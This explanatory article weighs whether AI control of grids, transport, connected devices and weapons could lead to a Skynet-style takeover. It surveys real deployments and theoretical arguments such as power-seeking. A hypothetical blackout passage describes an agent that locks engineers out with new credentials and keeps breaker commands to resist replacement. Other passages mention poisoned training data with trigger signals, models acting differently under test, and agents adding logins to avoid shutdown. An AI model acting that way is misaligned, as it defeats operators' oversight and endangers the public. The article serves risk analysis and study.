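# AI control of cities, critical infrastructure and weapons, and the likelihood of a Skynet scenario

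## The Skynet scenario and how infrastructure is controlled

A Skynet scenario, named after the fictional defence computer in the *Terminator* films, is one in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system that controls weapons or infrastructure uses that control against its operators and resists being stopped. The idea has entered policy discussions as AI takes a larger part in running power grids, transport, connected devices and military machines. Some people think each new connection between AI and these systems makes such a scenario more likely, while others think rigorous testing and control mechanisms make it unlikely however many connections are made.

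### The plot and the early argument about it

In the first two Terminator films, a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the US military, which wants to respond to attacks without human error or slow reactions. Skynet goes online in August 1997 with control of the nuclear arsenal, learns quickly and becomes self-aware 25 days later. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States, and builds factories that make robots to kill the survivors. By the third film, Skynet has spread as software across thousands of servers, so there is no central computer to destroy.

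Apart from the time travel, the Skynet story rests on four claims: people give a machine control of weapons, the machine acquires a goal opposed to theirs, it resists shutdown, and it wins. The machine does not need to be self-aware, although the films treat self-awareness as the turning point. Missiles fired by a machine with no inner life would do the same damage.

Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, gave an early version of the optimistic reply in Live Science's *Science Fiction or Fact*, which used Predator drones as its example of military autonomy. Zilberstein said engineers could already build a system that would destroy the world when it detected the right conditions, but no nuclear-armed state would hand launch decisions to a computer that might have a bug. The systems that armies were likely to build would have narrow abilities. They might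 watch a region and perhaps shoot, but they would not replace a general. Zilberstein argued that simple safeguards would keep such systems from threatening more people than their designers intended.

The worry about a Skynet scenario is partly about dependence on machines. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described to Live Science a robot factory that stops following orders. People try to cut its electricity, but the robots running the power station refuse. They try to stop deliveries of material, but the robots driving the trucks refuse too. No single machine in the story has much power, but every way of stopping one depends on another machine.

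Competition is the other concern. Tamlyn Hunt points out in Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* that the Pentagon justifies military AI by the speed it adds to decisions, and that this reasoning provides no clear limit that would exclude nuclear weapons. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, told Hunt that governments are less likely to give AI control of nuclear weapons than of conventional ones. But he conceded that they might do so because, in a crisis full of AI-made disinformation, an AI system could be better than a person at judging what was real.

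Zilberstein's reply therefore makes two forecasts, one about governments and one about engineering. The engineering forecast has held up poorly, because an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and acts through software tools or machines) can now run on a general-purpose model rather than one built for a single job. The forecast about governments is still unresolved, and it depends on rivals continuing to show restraint when each fears being slower than the others.

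### Sensors, controllers and the levels of a plant

Machines already control most infrastructure, in a sense that doesn't involve AI. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how this works. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical processes, and its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, makes the correction. The sensor then measures again.

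Engineers call it closed-loop control when the loop runs without waiting for a person. Each cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes, and people often cannot act fast or regularly enough to replace it. The on-site controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that follows fixed instructions. In systems spread over a wide area, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software oversees the PLCs. It polls the field sites every few seconds or every minute, shows operators the state of the whole system and sends out new set points. In one of NIST's examples, it can stop a train from entering a flooded section of railway. Some hazardous plants add a simple, separate safety instrumented system that forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

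Engineers arrange infrastructure control systems in layers known as the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each layer.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses listed by CISA |
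|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant management systems, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
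| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computers | Language models and AI agents for office work, threat detection |

In this layout, the most general AI sits farthest from the physical equipment. Levels 0 to 3 typically use narrow predictive models, while language models are used at levels 4 and 5, often on data copied out of the plant. This distance gives only limited protection because instructions pass down through the levels. A production plan made at level 3 can become a set point at level 2 and a pump speed at level 1, even if no AI controls the pump directly. For the same reason, CISA recommends designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI persistent access to it. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

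### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

What an AI system may do without human approval matters more than the level at which it operates. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a 2026 survey of AI in computer operations, defines authority by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. The survey distinguishes authority from capability. A simple controller can have the authority to carry out one pre-approved repair without any general ability to diagnose faults, while a fluent model that chooses its own lines of inquiry may have no authority to change a setting. Skynet is frightening because it has both great capability and great authority, whereas a thermostat has only a little authority and a chatbot that advises an engineer has none.

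Three degrees of authority cover most cases. At the lowest, the AI advises and a person carries out every action. At the next, the AI prepares an action and performs it once a person approves. At the highest, it acts alone within limits that people have set. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to grant and withdraw agents' permissions, includes the same three steps in its scale. The scale also has a lower step, where the agent only observes, and a higher one, where it can delegate authority to other agents.

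Slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (2025) describe a control-room assistant that works at the middle degree of control. The tool processes the many alarms that follow a disturbance, reports that the grid's frequency is falling, and prompts the operator for a yes or no before it changes the output of power stations. Whether that answer is a real decision depends on how much the operator knows and how many such requests arrive in an hour. An operator who always presses yes has in effect let the machine act alone, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems with requiring human approval.

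Grid engineers also have good reasons to let some systems act without asking a person. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches forms of oversight to tasks. Balancing loads within milliseconds, or stopping an electrical failure from spreading, leaves no time for a person to decide, so automation acts alone with built-in safeguards. Predictive maintenance can run by itself under a supervisor who can interrupt it. Restoring service after an outage should wait for a person's approval, because an error could do major harm. In a large crisis, people set the goals and limits themselves. The scheme is sensible, but it gives full autonomy to the fastest and most physical tasks, and CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

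### One blackout, three causes

A machine can do harm without turning against people. Suppose a city's grid company lets an AI agent adjust the output of power stations and open and close breakers on its own, within limits, and the city loses power one hot evening.

An AI system might cause harm by malfunctioning, without having any goal opposed to its operators. For example, if a sensor freezes at its early-morning reading, an agent controlling a power grid could treat demand as low and cut local generation, causing the lines that bring in power from outside to overload and trip. Similar failures can happen without AI. NIST describes how the failure of a microwave link in a grid's SCADA system could leave operators unable to monitor the grid, take a large generating unit offline, black out a substation and unbalance the whole network, with effects on refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

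An outsider may instead hijack a system that was working as intended. An attacker could tamper with the agent's training data so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular signal, a type of attack that Sharma and Pursiainen describe. On that signal, the agent would open the breakers. The attacker could equally steal an engineer's password and open them directly.

Or the company may have lost control of the agent. The company told it to keep costs down, then decided to replace it. The agent, still pursuing low costs, has created new credentials for itself and locked the engineers out. When they cut its connection, the breakers open on instructions it had stored in the field controllers. This version fits the definition of loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), in which human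 oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

The three blackouts look identical from the street, but each needs a different response from engineers. Switching off a faulty agent removes the fault, although the lines still need restoring. Ending a hijack means finding the intruder and closing the way in, and the intruder may fight back. In the last case, the company's own system resists the engineers, so replacing it with a clean copy of the same model may bring the problem back. Engineers may not know which case they have. CISA's advice to log an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines would help them find out.

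The categories can overlap. If the intruder is an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, the grid company has suffered a hijack and the developers have lost control. Engineers also use "loss of control" in an older, plainer sense, which appears in NIST's guide, to mean that operators can no longer get commands through to their equipment, something a cut cable can cause.

AI researchers use "loss of control" to cover more than the Skynet scenario. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active cases, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive ones, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust. The Skynet scenario is an active case, while a city whose engineers have forgotten how to run the grid by hand is partway to a passive one. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili,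 Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does, and describes that state as hypothetical.

### The chain of four links

For an AI system to do what Skynet does, four things have to go wrong. The system must have a goal opposed to its operators (explanations of why it might acquire one are theoretical and disputed). It must have access to physical systems, either given by people or gained by hacking. The safeguards meant to stop it must fail. Finally, people must be unable to take the systems back or manage without them.

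Write G for the opposed goal, A for access, F for the failure of safeguards and R for the failure of recovery, all within some fixed period such as ten years. The probability of the full scenario is then

P(G, A, F and R) = P(G) × P(A | G) × P(F | G, A) × P(R | G, A, F)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(F | G, A) is the chance that safeguards fail against a system that already has both an opposed goal and access. The links need not occur in this order. In the films, the system gets access first and the goal later. The first three links alone describe an attack that people eventually stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) would class a severe attack of this kind as "bounded loss of control", which is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. It reserves "strict loss of control" for events that are maximally severe and permanent.

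A system can malfunction without having an opposed goal, and in a hijack the hostile goal may belong to a human attacker. Accident statistics and cyberattack records can therefore help estimate the later links, but neither gives a value for P(G).

Multiplying small probabilities gives a very small one, which makes this kind of estimate appealing but can also make it misleading. If each of the four links had a 10% chance and the links were independent, the scenario would have a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the opposed goal still had a 10% chance, but each of the three later links had a 50% chance once that goal existed, the scenario's chance would be 1.25%, or 125 times higher. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from dependence between the links.

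There are good reasons to expect dependence, which Dyer's factory story also illustrates. A system skilled enough to seize access is probably also skilled at getting around safeguards. If an opposed goal survives until deployment, the tests missed it, perhaps because the system behaved well during them. If the controller and its monitor run on the same underlying model, one flaw can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Repair crews need electricity, telephones and fuel, all of which the attack may have cut off.

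Dependence between the links can also reduce the risk. Clear evidence of opposed goals in laboratory tests would make the first link look more likely, but it would also give operators a reason to withhold access, which would make the second less likely. This depends on the evidence appearing in time and on someone acting on it.

The nearest published counterpart to the chain is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI. The report ties the risk of losing control to an AI system's capabilities, its propensities and the environment in which people deploy it. Propensities correspond roughly to the first link, and capabilities bear on all the later ones. The report divides the environment into access, the channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions, what its operators authorise it to do. It lists energy grids among the critical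 environments.

Integrating AI more widely into infrastructure most directly increases its access, since an agent that already has authority over breakers or vehicles does not have to seize it. Integration can also weaken safeguards if one operator supervises more machines than anyone can follow, and it can make recovery harder if people lose manual skills and systems come to depend on each other. Neither effect is inevitable. The same AI can find failing equipment early, and a company that keeps a manual fallback and practises using it may be able to connect many systems and still disconnect them when necessary. Integration has no obvious direct effect on whether a model has a goal opposed to human interests.

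Testing mainly addresses the first and third links. Developers can look for opposed goals before they release a model, and operators can check that limits and shutdown mechanisms hold. But Somani and colleagues caution that models may operate differently in testing environments, so a good result is weaker evidence of how a system will behave in use if that system can recognise a test than it would be for a valve. Testing does not itself remove an AI's access, but a bad result can persuade an operator to remove it. To test recovery, people need to switch the AI off and try to run the grid without it.

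## How much control AI has today over grids, transport, connected devices and weapons

AI's access to physical equipment is the easiest part of a Skynet scenario for outsiders to observe, because companies and governments leave a record of contracts, announcements and regulatory filings when they connect the two. That public record is most complete for electricity and least complete for weapons. In most places, AI still only makes forecasts and gives advice. Some systems act on their own, a few on a large scale, but each does a narrow job.

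### Old automation and new AI

Some of what people call AI control is decades old and involves no learning. CISA defines AI broadly enough to include some safety instrumented systems and ladder logic, the step-by-step rules that engineers write into a PLC. It separates these from machine learning, in which a model learns rules from data. Language models are machine learning models that respond to written prompts. They usually include some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Agents can run on language models or other kinds of machine learning.

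A system's place on the scale from advising to acting alone means little unless we also know what kind of software it is. A protective relay, which opens a breaker when the current gets too high, has always acted alone and can cut off power to a whole district. Engineers can list in advance every condition that will trigger it. They can't do that for a model trained to set voltages, but it can only set voltages, which doesn't require any representation of its operators. Of the AI now in use, only language-model agents have anything like the general ability that a Skynet scenario needs.

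### Forecasts and advice on the power grid

Most of the AI tools that energy companies have tried or adopted forecast things such as demand or prices, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings at two American utilities of $20 million from optimising dispatch (the choice of which power stations run, and how hard) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Forecasts don't switch anything on or off, though a bad one can leave too few power stations ready on a hot evening.

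Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities have been slower to go further, partly because AI systems' outputs are uneven and hard to audit. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. That would be a serious problem after a blackout, when engineers need to tell a malfunction from a hijack.

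Some grid operators now use language-model agents as advisers. The California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, must review more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission lines. About 3,000 outages are active at any time, and analysts need around 40 hours to review each day of outages. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a group of agents that now checks more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. One agent writes the nightly report and flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change.

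These are a vendor's figures, since Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system. Human reviewers keep final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. This protects well against bad recommendations but less well against problems the agents fail to flag, because a reviewer with hundreds of machine-checked requests has little reason to open one that the agents passed. When an audience member at an engineering conference asked about events that a model misses, a panel that included Khuhro recommended comparing AI outputs with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence weakens as reviewers come to rely on the agents' flags.

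Other control-room assistants have even less authority. According to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), the German research organisation Fraunhofer designed its GridCompanion to simplify analysis without interfering with grid operations. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a "co-pilot" in which language models coordinate specialised agents, one for scheduling power stations and another for simulating hurricane damage. Every number comes from an established engineering tool, and the system verifies it before the operator sees it. Argonne has tested GridMind on standard simulated grids. On Khuhro's panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave a reason for such caution, saying that language models make up types of grid data that don't exist and sometimes ignore instructions.

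### Grid systems that act alone

The clearest public case of AI acting alone on a national grid is in Switzerland. Supply and demand must constantly match to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they don't, Swissgrid, the national grid operator, activates "control energy", which is extra or reduced output that it buys from suppliers. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a tool called the Optimizer now predicts the imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without human approval. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

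The Optimizer began as an advisory tool, but the need for human approval was later removed for ordinary reasons. Control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise the usage rate. At a joint meeting, the teams involved decided to try it properly and use it as much as possible. Between January and May 2025 they automated it, which solved the problem by removing an approval step that had become a nuisance.

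The Optimizer still has far less authority than Skynet. It chooses among offers in a market for one service, and a wrong choice would waste money or leave an imbalance for operators and other controls to correct. Steiner calls it AI but doesn't describe the underlying model, so it is unclear how much of it is learned rather than conventional optimisation.

In Japan, Chubu Electric Power Grid uses machine learning to choose voltage settings for long lines in the Nagano region, where solar power makes the voltage fluctuate. According to Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, the company used a year of past grid data to calculate the best settings for generators, transformers and other voltage equipment, then trained models on the results. Since May 2023 the models have produced settings from live data. Fukuzawa and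 colleagues call this "on-line control" but also say that operators achieve good voltages "with the assistance of AI". Whether the system advises or acts alone depends on whether someone confirms the settings.

More ambitious controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. These models do well in simulated grid competitions. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that their use on real grids remains limited because standard training maximises average reward. This does not guarantee that a model will avoid a catastrophic action in the rare situations when a grid most needs a good controller.

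Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, thinks this caution is fading. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he writes that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee doesn't say how many operators are doing this, and he has a commercial interest in the warning because Dragos sells security monitoring for industrial systems. In the same month, Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) described AI that modifies grid operations as a possible result of further advances. The Swiss case shows that AI already does this in at least one place, but no public evidence shows that it is common.

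### The Genesis Mission

The largest American effort to build AI for the grid is part of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that brings the research and computing of 17 national laboratories into one AI platform (Medeiros Coad, 2026, *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid*). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme funds tools that help manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. Argonne's GridMind is part of the work.

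Much of the grid research concerns foundation models, which are large models that many users can adapt to their own tasks. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists forecasting, fault detection and support for control and operations among the possible uses. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* reports that researchers checked one grid model, GENCO, against a full year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network, which has 1,200 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet). This is a much better test than one on an invented grid, but it used recorded data, so the model's answers could not affect anyone's electricity.

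As a step between simulation and use, researchers connected an AI controller for local grids to real inverters and batteries while a computer simulated the rest of the grid, according to Sandia Lab News. In the grid results published so far, AI provides information about the grid more than it controls it. If many utilities later adapt the same foundation model, they could all inherit any flaw in it. The most direct move towards AI control is in nuclear power. Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the Energy Department aims to automate reactor control as well as cut licensing paperwork, according to Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*.

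### Thermostats, chargers and virtual power plants

Software already routinely controls devices in people's homes without anyone approving each action. In a virtual power plant, a company controls a large number of small devices, such as car chargers, batteries and heat pumps, so that together they act like one power station. When electricity is scarce, the software delays charging or draws on batteries. Owners agree to this in advance, usually for a lower bill.

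In *Residential VPP hits 2GW* (2025), Kraken claims to control more than 2 gigawatts of residential devices, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, through a platform it describes as AI-powered. Latief (2025), in *Kraken's virtual power plant hits 2GW milestone*, puts the number of devices at over 500,000, or about 4 kilowatts each. Kraken later said in *No coal for Christmas!* that it had passed the capacity of Europe's largest coal plant. A command that switched hundreds of thousands of chargers at once would matter to the grid, even though no single charger does.

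The capacity of virtual power plants in North America rose from 33 gigawatts in 2024 to 37.5 in 2025, and the number of deployments rose from 1,459 to 1,940, according to figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie in Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024* (2025). The average deployment shrank from about 23 megawatts to 19, so control became more spread out as the total grew. Homes made up 10.2% of the capacity sold on wholesale markets, according to the American Public Power Association, which cites the same research. These figures cover all kinds of remote control, so they include utilities that turn down air conditioners by a fixed rule on hot afternoons as well as those that use a learned model.

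The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were about 21 billion connected devices worldwide in 2025, including cameras, meters, appliances and factory sensors. Most contain little or no AI. Many, such as security cameras, can only observe, while a building controller may run heating, ventilation and door locks. Whoever can send software updates, normally the manufacturer, usually has the most control over these devices. For example, an AI application that schedules a charger has to stay within the charger's built-in limits, but an update can replace those limits.

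Building controls also provide one of the earliest examples of a learned model that acts alone. In 2016 Google began using models from its DeepMind laboratory to recommend cooling settings for its data centres. As at Swissgrid, the system only gave advice at first, and carrying out that advice by hand was extra work for operators. By 2018 the models were applying the settings themselves. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those expected to save the most energy. A separate local controller checked each instruction against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time.

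### Roads, railways and air traffic

Driverless taxis are the most visible example of trained models controlling machines in real time. Waymo's cars use these models to recognise their surroundings and plan a path, then steer and brake many times a second. Remote staff can provide guidance when a scene is unclear, but they don't drive the car. Waymo passed 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and has grown well beyond that since. Baidu's Apollo Go service in China reported the same weekly figure in October 2025. The software in each car chooses its actions within rules set by the company, which can change the software across its whole fleet.

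Adaptive traffic signals date from the 1970s. Systems such as Sydney's SCATS count vehicles with detectors in the road and adjust the green time by formula. Google's newer Green Light project uses driving data to suggest better timings, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. Alibaba's City Brain, which began work in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in 2016, analysed video from traffic cameras, adjusted the lights itself at more than 100 junctions in its first district, and cleared routes for ambulances. Hangzhou later extended the platform to services such as parking and hospital payments. City Brain is probably the closest thing to the all-seeing city computer of fiction, but most of what it added after traffic lights handles records and payments and doesn't control machinery.

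Driverless trains have little to do with modern AI. The metro in Lille, France, has run without drivers since 1983, using fixed signalling rules on a closed track. Air traffic controllers still direct aircraft, and pilots still follow or question their instructions. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, using logic that engineers worked out in advance.

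The research project AI4REALNET is developing AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management, according to Enlit World. Its designs range from assistants that learn alongside people to autonomous systems under human supervision. One of its two electricity projects involves moving an assistant from simulation to a real control room, where it must alert the operator to problems with its data.

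### Targeting systems, drones and nuclear command

The largest publicly known role of military AI is also to advise people. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system combines satellite images, drone footage and other data on one map and suggests possible targets. A commander still approves each strike, and the system then helps staff pass the target to a weapon. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, according to the head of the US agency that manages part of the programme.

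The effect on that approval is hard to see from outside. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that speed, each person has more decisions to make and less time for each one. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers had spent as little as 20 seconds checking some of the people a system called Lavender marked as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine's sources were right, the officers' formal approval in those cases was close to meaningless.

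Some weapons have been able to attack targets without human input for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for a person's command, because there may be only seconds to respond. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, circles an area and dives at enemy radars. Both follow fixed rules about signals and speeds, which makes them more like a power grid's protective relay than like Skynet.

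The war in Ukraine has made it cheap to equip drones with AI that can finish an attack without a pilot. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot during the last part of the flight. If the drone has image recognition, the pilot can pick a target while the link still works and the drone can complete the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That gain is a strong reason to use autonomy, even for militaries that object to it in principle. A person still chooses the target in these attacks. UN investigators wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that any drone had selected and killed a person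 by itself.

Some armed drones can also coordinate attacks as a swarm. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another. These swarms were small, but software that coordinates three drones can in principle coordinate many more.

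No public evidence shows that any state has given AI authority to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Their statement does not rule out AI in the warning and intelligence systems leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. The head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, said that autumn that AI would support decisions about nuclear forces but never make them. The closest historical parallel to Skynet is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts it needed officers in a bunker to act, and it involved no machine learning. Much about its current state is secret.

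### How far one system reaches

Skynet controlled satellites, bombers, missiles and factories at once. Nothing in the public record comes close to that.

| System | Highest authority | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| California ISO's outage agents | Advise | Outage requests in the western United States |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer | Acts alone | Control energy in one country |
| Kraken | Acts alone | Over 500,000 home energy devices |
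| Waymo | Acts alone | One company's cars |
| City Brain | Acts alone on signals | Traffic lights in a city, plus public services |
| Maven Smart System | Advises, people approve strikes | Targeting across US forces |

The AI systems with the most authority to act have narrow abilities, and the most general systems mainly give advice. These systems run on different software, belong to different organisations and share no channel through which one could command the rest. An AI system would have to break into most of them before it could use them all.

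The suppliers of AI models are much more concentrated than the systems that use them. Argonne tried GridMind with several language models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave both companies, along with Google and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Copies of the same model in a control room and a military headquarters may well share weaknesses and may depend on the same data centres, but their common origin does not by itself give them a shared memory or a joint plan.

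In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that grids, transport and communications increasingly rely on AI, which itself relies on electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course, and they want safeguards in place before changes become too expensive to undo.

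Their statement that AI is becoming "essential" to managing the grid fits the evidence on forecasting better than the evidence on control. A utility can depend on AI forecasts without letting the software operate its breakers. Lee asks whether a plant could run by hand, or on its older systems, if its AI supplier disappeared overnight. In a Skynet scenario, the mutual dependence of AI and the grid could hinder both sides. A hostile system that blacked out a region would endanger the data centres it ran on once their backup generators ran out of fuel. People who tried to stop it by cutting the power might also disable services they needed for the recovery.

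### What surveys and inventories miss

General surveys of AI adoption are of little use for measuring how much control AI has. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, from text analysis to machines that move autonomously. In 2025, 20% said they did, up from 13.5% a year earlier. A water company would count towards that figure whether it used a chatbot to summarise emails or let a model run its pumps.

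In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and submit their policies for it (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). The utilities will then report twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). Most known uses are modest. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, and the state's power authority analyses drone images to manage vegetation near its lines.

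The Commission's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This includes almost everything, but a complete list would still need to record how much authority each system has. Utilities would also need to know which of their equipment contains AI. They may not, because equipment makers can put a small trained model inside a controller or add one in an update, and the buyer may think of it as an ordinary feature.

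When New York's government agencies listed their own AI systems, the published inventory omitted several high-profile programmes, News From The States reports. Those were civilian systems covered by a transparency policy. Armed forces have no comparable duty to publish, and they have good reasons to hide what their weapons can do and occasionally to exaggerate it. Companies also have reasons to call ordinary software AI. Public evidence therefore probably overstates how much AI runs commercial products and understates how much authority it has in secret military systems.

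## Theoretical arguments about whether a machine would turn on its operators

Outsiders can often find out which breakers, chargers and weapons an AI system can reach, but no contract or filing records what goal it would use them for. The oldest reason to think its goal might conflict with its operators' is the theoretical argument that a machine could come to resist them even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because staying switched on helps with almost any job.

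### The power-seeking argument in a control room

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008, when he proposed that capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the phrase refers to behaviour rather than to instincts or feelings. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a shorter version of the argument from its co-author Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

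In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form, now known as instrumental convergence. Some means raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many agents would probably pursue them. Power-seeking means gaining resources, access or freedom from interference because they help in this way. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the idea part of a longer argument about real systems. Carlsmith asked whether people would build machines that plan and understand their own situation, how hard it would be to give them the right goals, and whether the failures could grow large enough for people to lose power.

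The argument holds only if the machine plans well, its goal differs from what its operators intended, and control or survival would help it reach that goal. A control room might contain two systems. One is a narrow controller, like the Japanese voltage system, that reads measurements and picks settings for transformers and generators. The other is a general-purpose agent built on a language model. It reads alarms and emails, writes and runs code, and can send commands to the same equipment.

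The two differ most in planning. Engineers can train the narrow controller to look ahead, so that it accepts a slightly low voltage now to avoid an overloaded line in an hour. But its inputs are voltages and power flows, and its outputs are equipment settings. None of these represent the engineers or the server it runs on, so it can't make a plan that involves them. The agent's underlying model has learned about engineers, passwords, backups and shutdowns from text, so the agent can work out from a maintenance notice that it will be offline by midnight and how that would affect its task.

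Either system can have a faulty goal. Sienicki and Sienicki define the fault in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let G_H(π) be how well a policy π serves the operators' stated purpose, and G_S(π) its score under the goal the designers specified. The two can differ harmlessly if G_S = aG_H + b, with a greater than zero, because both then rank every policy in the same order. The specification is defective when the operators would reject at least one of the top-scoring policies under G_S. For example, a controller scored only on the voltages of connected customers could improve its score by disconnecting the district with the worst voltages.

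The agent has the same problem in a form that is harder to inspect. Its behaviour comes from training on many tasks and from a written instruction such as "keep costs down". Both may leave open what it should do when keeping costs down conflicts with letting engineers replace it.

How useful survival is to a system depends on what the system can represent and affect. Suppose the narrow controller trains in a simulator that ends each run when the grid blacks out. It will learn to prevent blackouts, because the end of a run cuts off its reward. Mathematically this is self-preservation, and it is what the power company wants. The simulator never included the controller's real off switch, so the controller learned nothing about it in training. The agent, however, can foresee an engineer cutting its connection, and its tools might let it prevent this, for instance by creating a second login.

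Even then, an agent wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an agent's goal favours staying on only when continuing has a higher expected value, with all drawbacks counted, than accepting the interruption. Accepting may be better if the task is already finished, another system is about to take over, or the goal itself gives weight to authorised shutdowns. The argument that an agent would seek more resources is limited in a similar way. An extra option with no drawbacks can't lower the best result an agent could achieve, but real resources take time to obtain, and acquiring them may provoke a response.

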